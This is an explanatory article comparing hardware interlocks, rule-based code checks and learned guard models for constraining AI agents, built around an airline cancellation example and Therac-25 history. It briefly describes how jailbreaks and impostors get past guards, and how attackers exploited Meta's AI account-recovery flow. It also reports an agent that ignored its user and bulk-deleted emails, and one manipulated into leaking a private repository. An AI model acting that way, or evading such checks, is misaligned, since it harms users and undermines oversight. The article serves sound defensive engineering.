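# Hardware and symbolic guardrails versus learned guard models for AI safety

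## What guardrails do and the three ways to build one

A guardrail, or guard, is a component outside an AI model or agent, called the guarded system, that inspects the system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block any of them. The guard enforces a policy, which states what the guarded system must not do, such as a list of banned topics or an airline's rules on cancelling tickets. Engineers build guards in three ways. A hardware safeguard is a physical device or arrangement that makes a dangerous state impossible, or forces a safe one, whatever the software does. A symbolic guardrail is an explicit rule that ordinary deterministic code checks, with no learned model in the decision. A learned guard model is a trained model, often a language model, that judges whether content or an action breaks the policy.

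The first guards were devices and rules. An interlock that cuts a machine's power when someone opens its door, for example, needs no software. Software engineers later wrote guards as code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard kinds: access control, which determines who may do what; input sanitisation, which stops commands typed into a web form from running in a database; and information-flow control, which stops confidential data from leaking. These methods are hard to apply to language models because the models take in and produce free text, and the same forbidden request can be worded in any number of ways. So developers began adding a second model to judge that text. Research on AI agents now relies heavily on such models, and Hong and colleagues think it relies on them too much.

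A trained model used as a guard can respond to meaning, which a fixed rule mostly can't. But the model also makes mistakes, and what an operator loses by relying on it is harder to determine than what the operator gains.

### What is not a guard

People most often confuse guards with safety training, in which developers adjust the model itself, using example answers and feedback from people or other models, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. A guard doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can put one around a model that another company trained, and can replace the guard without retraining the model.

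The guard and the model also give an attacker two separate obstacles. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. It treats the guard as a function that takes a text and returns either "allow" or "block". If the guard returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer. A jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the guard returns "allow" and the model also produces the harmful answer. The value of the second obstacle depends on how often the same prompt gets past both.

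Rules in a prompt are not a guard either. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents, including one for a simulated airline. The airline agent receives its policy as text in its instructions before each conversation. The policy includes a warning about the programming interface that connects the agent to the booking database: "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". The agent, a trained model, has to apply the rules itself before it acts. If it misapplies one, the booking changes anyway, because there is no guard on cancellations.

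### Where a guard can sit

The earliest place a guardrail can act is on the user's prompt, before the model runs. Blocking a prompt there saves computation, but the guard has to predict harm from the request alone. One early method measured a prompt's perplexity, which is how improbable its words are to a language model. Some automated attacks append a near-gibberish suffix to a harmful request, and these suffixes have very high perplexity. Wang and colleagues point out that the method is limited to attacks of this type; a jailbreak in fluent English does not have unusual perplexity.

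A guard can also sit after the model and check its answer. It then works from the actual output instead of predicting it from the prompt, but the operator has already paid to generate that output. Other guards read the model's internal signals while it is producing text. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

Agents add one more position for a guard, which can receive a proposed tool call before the software runs it. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. At each step, the model either writes a message to the user or issues a tool call, which consists of a function name and its arguments, such as `cancel_ticket` with a ticket number. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the loop continues.

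An agent's tool calls often need to be checked before they run. Under the *τ²-Bench* airline policy, the agent may not write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and it must get a "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking. If the agent cancels a ticket without that "yes", a guard that reads only outgoing messages can't catch the mistake until the agent tells the customer, after the ticket has already been cancelled.

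Errors of this sort also happen outside simulations. An earlier version of Hong and colleagues' study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, cites two cases in which an agent caused harm through a tool. In one, an agent running on OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, ignored its user's instructions and bulk-deleted emails. In the other, an attacker manipulated an agent into fetching data from a private code repository and publishing it in a public one.

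A guard in this position protects only the traffic that passes through it, so no relevant action must be able to bypass it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation.

### One cancellation, three guards

In the simulated airline, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The agent must first obtain a user ID, the reservation ID and a reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel and must transfer the case to a person. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the booking is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. After some discussion, the agent proposes to cancel the reservation.

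With a hardware safeguard, the computer that runs the agent has no physical connection to the booking system. The agent can write that it has cancelled the ticket, but it can't send any signal to the database. The safeguard needs no information, so it works the same for an honest customer and a thief, and for a well-behaved agent and one that an attacker controls. But the agent can't carry out legitimate cancellations either. The airline will probably want those, so a clerk reads the agent's recommendation and types it in, which makes the clerk the route to the database. If the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, the missing connection protects very little. The safeguard also fails if someone connects the machine, say through a second network that the designers forgot about.

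The symbolic version permits some cancellations and blocks others. Hong and colleagues use this same example, in which code checks that the requester's ID matches the ticket owner's ID (`user == ticket.user`) before the cancellation runs. The rule compares only these two strings and ignores the rest of the conversation, so pleading can't change the result, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

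But the comparison is reliable only if its inputs are. In Hong and colleagues' implementation, the unguarded cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, while the guarded one also takes a user ID. The agent supplies this ID after getting it from the customer, who only has to state it under the airline policy. (The policy for the benchmark's simulated shop is stricter. It requires the agent to look the customer up by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given an ID.) An impostor who knows the owner's ID can type it in. The two IDs then match, and the rule, working as written, lets the impostor cancel the ticket. The weak point is grounding, the step that turns free text or sensor data into the facts that a rule refers to. An airline could fix this by taking the ID from a login session that the agent can't alter.

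A rule can also be too narrow. If the airline lets a husband cancel for his wife with her written consent, the ID check will still block his request, because her consent is in an email and the rule doesn't check emails.

A check can also fail to run properly. This happened in 2026 with Meta's AI-assisted tool for helping locked-out Instagram users recover their accounts. Like the airline's check, the tool's check was a simple comparison, in this case between the email address a requester gave and the one on the account. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reproduces Meta's explanation that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from properly verifying the match, so it sent password-reset links to addresses with no tie to the account. Attackers could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

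The misuse seems to have begun around April 17, and Meta found the flaw on May 31. Meta counted 20,225 compromised accounts but, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, considers this an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, citing the New York Times, gives a larger figure of about 34,000 for all affected accounts, of which roughly 20,000 were compromised. Meta reportedly blamed the verification systems around the model rather than the model itself. The case shows how much can go wrong when a simple comparison fails on one code path, but if Meta is right, it is little evidence of whether chatbots are gullible.

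The third version is a learned guard. It takes in the conversation and the proposed tool call, usually along with the policy, and judges whether the cancellation is legitimate. It can use information that the ID rule can't. For example, the airline's insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, and a learned guard can decide whether "my doctor would rather I didn't fly" is a health reason. It can also detect when a customer gives one name at the start and another ten messages later, or weigh the husband's email.

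A learned guard model can't check a claim against facts it isn't given. Without the booking record, for example, it can't distinguish a reservation's owner from a polite impostor who has the reservation number. It can also block an honest customer whose story is muddled. Because it responds to language, an attacker can choose wording that gets past it. Hong and colleagues mainly object that nobody can prove in advance what such a guard will let through. It makes bad actions less likely but can't rule them out.

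### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A guard can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a forbidden item that the guard lets through, such as the impostor's cancellation. A false alarm, or false positive, is a permitted item that the guard blocks, such as the honest customer's cancellation. Both are defined relative to the policy as it stands, so if the airline forgot to prohibit something harmful, a guard that allows it has followed a flawed policy and has not missed anything.

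The two error rates have different denominators. The miss rate is the share of *forbidden* items that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of *permitted* items that the guard blocks. Wang and colleagues measure both, under the names "pass guardrail rate" and "false positive rate". They separately measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that end with a harmful answer from the whole system. This rate can be lower than the miss rate because the model may refuse a prompt that the guard let through.

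Many learned guards output a score $s$ instead of a yes or no. A higher score means a violation looks more likely. The operator picks a threshold $t$, and the guard blocks whenever $s \ge t$. The miss rate is $P(s < t \mid \text{forbidden})$ and the false alarm rate is $P(s \ge t \mid \text{permitted})$. Raising $t$ can increase the miss rate and lower the false alarm rate, but it can't do the opposite to either.

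Suppose the airline's agent proposes 1,000 cancellations, of which 50 break the policy and 950 are fine. The counts below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Guard blocks at a score of | Misses (of 50 forbidden) | False alarms (of 950 permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20 (40%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 0.5 or more | 8 (16%) | 19 (2%) |
| 0.2 or more | 2 (4%) | 95 (10%) |

Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 12 more bad cancellations and blocks 17 more good ones. That is about 1.4 false alarms for each miss avoided, which looks like a good trade. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.2 stops only 6 more bad cancellations and blocks another 76 good ones, or nearly 13 false alarms for each miss avoided. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm means a short wait for a human agent and a miss means that a stranger has cancelled somebody's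 flight home, 13 to 1 may well be acceptable. For a guard on a search box, it probably isn't. Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other, so to reduce both, the airline needs a guard whose scores better separate bad cancellations from good ones.

The other two versions have no threshold to adjust. Across the same 1,000 proposals, the missing cable gives no misses and 950 false alarms, as long as it stays missing. The ID rule's errors depend on how the airline wrote the rule and where the IDs come from. If impostors are getting through with stolen IDs, the airline has to change how it verifies who is asking.

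## Hardware safeguards

The airline's missing cable stops every cancellation, good or bad. Most hardware safeguards are more selective. They let a machine run until a physical quantity crosses a fixed limit, then force the machine into a state where it can't do harm.

### How an interlock and a reactor trip work

One hardware safeguard is a switch on the gate in the fence around an industrial robot. The robot's motors have power only while the switch is closed. When someone opens the gate, the switch's contacts separate and the motors lose power. Springs then clamp the brakes onto the joints, because the electric current that held the brakes open has stopped. The robot's software may still be issuing commands to move, but the motors have no power to carry them out.

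A reactor trip works the same way, except that its sensors read continuous quantities, so engineers have to choose a limit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes one American design. An instrument measures a quantity such as coolant pressure. When the reading crosses the limit, a bistable, a device with two output states, flips and actuates relays in two separate sets of logic. When enough relays in a set have actuated, that set signals a card that opens the reactor trip breakers. This cuts power to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in under gravity and stop the chain reaction. The rods are fully in "within a handful of seconds", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*.

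"Enough relays" commonly means two channels out of four. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of tripping for no reason. The system misses an emergency only if at least three channels miss it, which has a probability of $4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4$, or about 4 in a million. It trips needlessly if at least two channels misfire together, which comes to about 6 in 10,000. Unlike a change of threshold, extra channels can reduce both errors at once. The arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently, though, and a design flaw common to all four would undo it. (Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a second protection system of a different design for this reason.)

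Engineers design these devices to need continuous power to stay in the dangerous state, and to return to the safe state when they lose it. A cut wire or a dead power supply therefore has the same effect as an open gate. In a boiling water reactor, the control rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. Instead, pressurised tanks store the energy to drive the rods upwards, and valves release it when they lose current.

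This default covers failures that interrupt a signal or a supply. It doesn't cover a contact that has welded shut or a sensor stuck at a normal reading, so engineers duplicate these parts and test them regularly. Many accident reports also involve an operator who deliberately bypassed an interlock while working on the machine.

### The Therac-25

In the 1980s a manufacturer left some hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, and relied on software instead. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence to reconstruct the accidents that followed.

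The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with roughly 100 times the current hit a metal target, which converted it to X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In a third turntable position, staff used a mirror and ordinary light to line up the patient, and the beam should have been off. The danger was that the strong beam could come on without the target in front of it.

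On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. The hardware could run without the computer, which only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of those circuits and interlocks. Switches still reported the turntable's position, but software interpreted their signals and controlled whether the beam could turn on. One programmer wrote that software in assembly language over several years.

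Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Investigators had to estimate the doses patients received because the machine's own readings were useless.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Software fault |
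|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | Unknown, possibly the counter fault |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No figure; well below the 1987 dose | Skin grafts, minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months | Editing fault |
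| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 in a reconstruction | Brain damage; died of the overdose within three weeks | Editing fault |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose, already terminally ill | Counter fault |

Both Tyler accidents began with a typing correction. The operator had entered "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen. Meanwhile, the machine was setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software checked for edits only during the first part of that time. If she made the change after that check and finished within the eight seconds, the software positioned the turntable for electrons but left the beam at X-ray strength. Leveson and Turner found no software check that the turntable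 position and beam settings matched.

The Therac-25 fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident and couldn't reproduce it. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the cause with the operator, but he had to practise typing fast enough to trigger the fault himself.

The machine detected a problem and shut off, but the beam had overwhelmed the radiation sensors, which then read far too low. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, with the message "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause". *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, explains that the operator could resume after a pause by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. She was used to harmless pauses and pressed "P". The first Tyler patient was getting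 up from the table when the second dose hit him. After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators had already asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

The counter fault was in the software interlock. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte variable was not zero. The set-up routine ran several hundred times before a treatment and added 1 to the variable on each pass. One byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 the Yakima operator pressed "set" when the variable was at zero and the turntable was still in the mirror position, and the beam came on at full energy. The repair was to set the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1 to it.

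The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had a Therac-20 on which students learned to give radiotherapy. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Borger experimented and traced the failures to unusual editing sequences, which triggered the same bug that had killed patients in Texas. On the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance, because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner document this only for the editing fault, not for the counter. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) makes the broader claim that the same flaws "weren't dangerous" on the Therac-20 because of its hardware.

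The Therac-20's hardware interlocks also hid the software bug. AECL reused Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode, and the only outward sign of trouble with them had been a blown fuse that nobody connected to the software.

In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The manufacturer, AECL, also added a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canada's regulator asked for one that November. AECL didn't install it, and four of the six overdoses came afterwards. The sensor would probably have caught the 1987 overdose. It's less clear that it would have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had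 asked for but the beam was wrong. The single-pulse circuit covers that case because it measures the radiation.

Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on AECL's poor engineering practice, weak follow-up of reports and repeated claims that overdoses were impossible, as well as on software errors. They conclude that a manufacturer shouldn't remove standard hardware interlocks when it adds computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. Fixing bugs one at a time was not enough, since "There is always another software bug." Hardware usually has fewer ways to fail, so engineers can protect against its failures more easily.

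### Safety integrity levels

In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of $10^{-11}$ without justification, and apparently considered only hardware failures. After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed the turntable switches and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at the Yakima hospital cited that claim to explain why they hadn't suspected the machine when a patient was first burned there.

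Functional safety, the branch of engineering for automatic protective systems, puts stricter conditions on such claims. Its general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safeguard needed no more than about once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Expected failures |
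|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | One in 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | One in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | One in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | One in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

For safeguards that work continuously or face frequent demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 4 then means between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ such failures per hour.

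A device needs more than a low estimated failure rate to earn a level. The standard distinguishes random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic ones, such as a mistake in a specification or a program. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from failure records. For systematic failures, the developer has to show how it wrote the requirements, reviewed the design, tested the device and controlled later changes, with stricter methods at higher levels. A clean test record can't replace this evidence. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident, and 500 trials without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, which would barely support level 2.

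Leveson thinks that engineers rely on such probabilities far too much. In 30 years of investigating accidents that involved software or reading reports of them, she writes, she always found an earlier risk assessment that had helped to persuade decision makers the accident couldn't happen. Her counterexample is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify, and no predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and in the 54 years after that it lost none that the programme covered. (Other things about submarines changed too, so the programme can't take all the credit.)

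For software, the standard mostly requires evidence about development rather than a calculated failure rate, so her objection is weaker there. Her second complaint still applies, though. Most standards concentrate on whether software meets its requirements, but in most accidents involving software the requirements were wrong.

### Hardware safeguards around AI systems

Emergency stops on robots are the most established of these safeguards, and the same rules apply to them whether or not a learned model controls the robot. An emergency stop either cuts power to the motors immediately or brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. On a fixed robot arm, the button usually acts through a safety circuit separate from the program that plans the movements.

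But some devices called emergency stops rely on software. Boston Dynamics' developer documentation for Spot, its four-legged robot, describes an emergency-stop service in which a program on the operator's side must check in with the robot at regular intervals. If the check-ins cease, the robot stops, just as the reactor does when it loses its signal, but here code carries out the stop. The service can cut power immediately, which makes a standing robot collapse, or have Spot settle on the ground first.

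Operators can also physically disconnect a system from outside networks. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on servers that customers can run without an internet connection. This is meant to keep the customer's data in, but it would also block an agent that tried to send something out. If some data has to cross, an operator can install a data diode, typically an optical link with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so that nothing can travel back. Neither measure stops people from carrying data across by hand. The Stuxnet worm, for example, probably reached the isolated computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant on a USB stick.

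Limits on outgoing bandwidth protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. These limits slow theft because the weights are so large. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give the company time to notice.

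However, the limit can't be much lower than the bandwidth customers need. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so a service that sends 1,000 answers a second needs about 24 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could copy the terabyte in just under four days. Anyone who can change a router's settings can also remove a limit set there. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore recommended physical bandwidth limits, and completely isolated networks for the most sensitive work, as defences against the most capable states. Anthropic's announcement is not evidence that any developer has fully carried out these recommendations.

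Simple limits on chips are already in use, but more sophisticated ones are still proposals. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia sold a version called the H800 in China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The limit stayed in place, but DeepSeek designed its model's communication around it and trained the model on 2,048 of these chips.

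*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective safeguard. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor how the chip is used, and block work that breaks agreed rules. The enclosure would be hardware, but the rules would be code and could contain bugs. Nvidia opposes any remote off switch, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that it would give attackers a way in. A limit fixed at the factory, like the H800's, avoids that problem because nobody can trigger it remotely, but nobody can adjust it to a new threat either.

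### What hardware can't detect

All of these devices respond to a physical quantity, such as speed, current, the presence of a connection or the volume of data, rather than to meaning. The H800's slower links are equally slow for a weather model and for a model that helps design weapons. A bandwidth limit that delays the transfer of a terabyte of stolen weights still lets through a few kilobytes of instructions for making a poison. A force limit on a robot arm can keep it from crushing someone's hand, but not from handing them a glass of bleach. At the airline, a cancellation by an impostor produces practically the same electrical signals as one by the owner.

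Hardware safeguards also need a safe state to force the system into. A robot arm in a cage has one. A reactor has one only in part, because its fuel still produces heat and needs cooling after the control rods drop. Cutting power to an aircraft in flight does not make it safe, so its designers have to provide something else to take over, such as a simpler, verified controller. For a chatbot, silence is usually safe. But if an operator disconnects an agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight and not yet booked the new one, the customer has no flight.

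## Rules enforced by ordinary code

Software between an agent and its tools can read information that a power switch cannot, such as the wording of a message, the name of the requested tool, and the fare class in a booking record. A programmer can write a rule about any of these. The rule's result follows logically from its inputs, so an engineer can work out in advance what it will do in a given case.

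### Word lists and patterns

The simplest rules compare text with a list of forbidden words. Google Cloud lets customers who build agents on its platform set up such a blocklist and choose whether it matches whole words, the same letters anywhere (even inside other words), or a regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern of characters. For example, the expression `\d{16}` matches any 16 digits in a row, the usual length of a payment card number. Matching letters anywhere can block harmless text. If an airline blocks "ass" this way, it will also block "passenger" and "business class".

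Patterns cause false alarms when harmless numbers have the same format as sensitive ones. This caused every false alarm in the evaluation in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026). The guard mistook a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number for card numbers, and a ticket number written like 123-45-6789 for a national insurance number. Adding a short checksum test would remove most of the card errors, because the last digit of a card number is calculated from the others and only about one in ten arbitrary numbers passes the test. To avoid the ticket number error, the guard would have to check the surrounding words.

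Whether a phrase is harmful can depend on the sentence it appears in. *EGS* (2026) built a word list for chatbots used in education. "Commit crimes" and "hate speech" received high risk scores, but pupils also use these phrases in ordinary questions, such as what the law does to teenagers who commit crimes. The developers removed such phrases or gave them less weight, leaving a list of 350 entries. The list therefore no longer catches the removed phrases when a pupil does mean harm.

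Blocklists miss terms that nobody added, including misspellings and words in other languages, as well as harmful requests phrased in innocent words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three learned guards over 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters for training data, one of them a blocklist of sexual vocabulary. The guards flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences as unsafe, often over privacy, intellectual property or political speech. Some of those flags may be wrong, since one guard's results often differed from those of the other two.

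Developers still use keyword lists because they are fast. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a guard for a family of Polish language models. The guard uses a keyword engine for slurs, personal data and known jailbreak phrases, and trained classifiers for harmful, erotic and aggressive text.

### Six mechanisms for checking an agent

An agent's tool calls are easier to check than its prose. A call to `cancel_ticket` has a fixed name and a ticket number in a fixed place, so a rule can check it without interpreting any wording. Hong and colleagues sort the rules that developers can apply to agents into six mechanisms and give an airline example of each.

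API validation checks a tool call against stated conditions before the tool runs. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that one program offers to others. In the airline example, the check compares the requester's ID with the ticket owner's. The idea is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, imagined an airline system in which a reservation clerk could cancel a booking if he supplied the passenger's name, but couldn't print the passenger list.

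The code can also look up facts that neither the customer nor the agent has supplied. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote rules for the *τ²-Bench* airline, each of which is a function

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}.$$

One flight cancellation rule takes the fare, booking time, insurance and any flown segments from the booking record. If the rule rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. In one benchmark task, the customer lies about the booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the rule handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most 1 of 16.

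A schema constraint checks only the form of an output. The schema lists the tools and the arguments each one takes, and the software rejects any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer. This blocks a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a call to `cancel_ticket` with a date in place of the ticket number, but it still allows a well-formed call that cancels another customer's ticket.

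Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. The airline example is to block every other tool until `authenticate_user` has succeeded. For any other tool $x$, this becomes

$$\neg\,\text{call}(x)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{authenticated},$$

where $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side comes true, and for ever if it never does. Despite the notation, the code needs only one yes-or-no variable, which it sets when the login succeeds.

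Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from it. In the airline example, a rule keeps information about other passengers from reaching the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an early system, ADEPT, that marked each new file with the highest secrecy level of any data that had gone into it.

However, a label usually records where a value came from, which doesn't settle whether the agent should use it. Suppose a customer asks the agent to email an itinerary to his wife, and the agent picks his boss's address from the same trusted profile. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested 50 attacks in which a value came from a trusted source but the user hadn't authorised its use. A check on origin alone let all 50 through. A stricter check, modelled on an earlier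 system called CaMeL, blocked all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Their own system blocked all 50 by also comparing each call with a record of what the user had asked for, so its protection depends on that record being right.

Under rule-based user confirmation, the software asks the customer to confirm and waits for a "yes" before it runs `cancel_ticket`. In the unguarded benchmark, the agent asks the question and interprets the answer. Code can also limit each "yes" to one change. *NOMOS* (2026) applied rules of this kind to recordings of an unguarded agent. Most of the calls the rules would have refused were second changes that the agent had made after a single "yes".

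A confirmation rule depends on the judgment of the person confirming, and a customer can satisfy it by pressing "yes" without reading. The software in *Agenra* (2026), another rule system for agents, checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

A response template replaces the agent's words with fixed text. After a cancellation, the software displays a standard summary, which keeps the agent from promising a refund the customer won't get. Misleading answers can cost an airline money, as in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. But a template only works for messages that someone can write in advance, and many customer questions can't be answered that way.

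### How much of a policy rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues looked for policies in benchmarks (sets of scored test tasks) to find out how much of a realistic policy these mechanisms could enforce. They found 80 benchmarks, from January 2022 to March 2026, that test the safety or security of agents with tools. Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no policy, and another 19 (24%) gave it only a vague goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe".

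These tests rely on their designers' common sense, which differs from one designer to another. One benchmark requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge from the social setting. CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for sales software, is internally inconsistent. One task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, but another requires it to answer an almost identical question, so nobody could write a rule that passes both.

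Only seven benchmarks had requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions, and five more gave too little information to classify. Of those seven, two had requirements that applied only to single tasks, and the other five all test agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues think this is because people can list the requirements for such an agent in advance, which is much harder for an assistant that can run any command on a computer. Their later results therefore apply to agents like the airline's and give little evidence about general assistants.

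The researchers analysed two of the five policies, the airline one from τ²-Bench and one for an in-car voice assistant from CAR-bench. Three of the remaining benchmarks were also about customer service, so for variety they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. It had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools, with no mention of how anyone would enforce them. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 then generated 5,138 candidates, from which the researchers derived 38 more requirements by sampling, merging and splitting.

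Many sentences in a policy aren't requirements. For example, 69 of the 120 sentences in the airline policy were out of scope, mostly because they only give the agent information. After removing such sentences, Hong and colleagues judged for each requirement whether any of the six mechanisms could enforce it.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by rules | Enforceable by API validation alone |
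|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench* airline | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| CAR-bench voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| MedAgentBench (policy written by models) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates raises the total from 61 to 88. Only five requirements, all of them medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which take the most effort to build.

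Including the policy written by models lowers the overall share of enforceable requirements. Without it, rules could enforce 59 of 69, or 86%. A more serious limitation is that the count gives every requirement the same weight, whether it concerns a patient's medication or the assistant's tone. The count also includes requirements that the researchers didn't know enough to enforce themselves. Of the 34 medical requirements, they built rules for 23 and found one already in place. The other ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

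### What rules did to the agents

Hong and colleagues then ran the three benchmarks with and without the rules. The agents had the full policy in their instructions either way, and another language model played the user. In the runs without rules, the same checks silently recorded violations without blocking anything.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, no rules | Task success, no rules | Task success, with rules | p-value for the change in success |
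|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench* airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| *τ²-Bench* airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench with adversarial users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured | – |

With the rules on, the violation rate was zero in every row. This was guaranteed, because the same rules that block violating calls also count the violations. A harmful call that the rules missed would have counted as safe with or without enforcement. The rate also covers only the requirements that rules can enforce. For example, an airline agent that invents a baggage allowance in conversation breaks the policy, but this is not counted as a violation.

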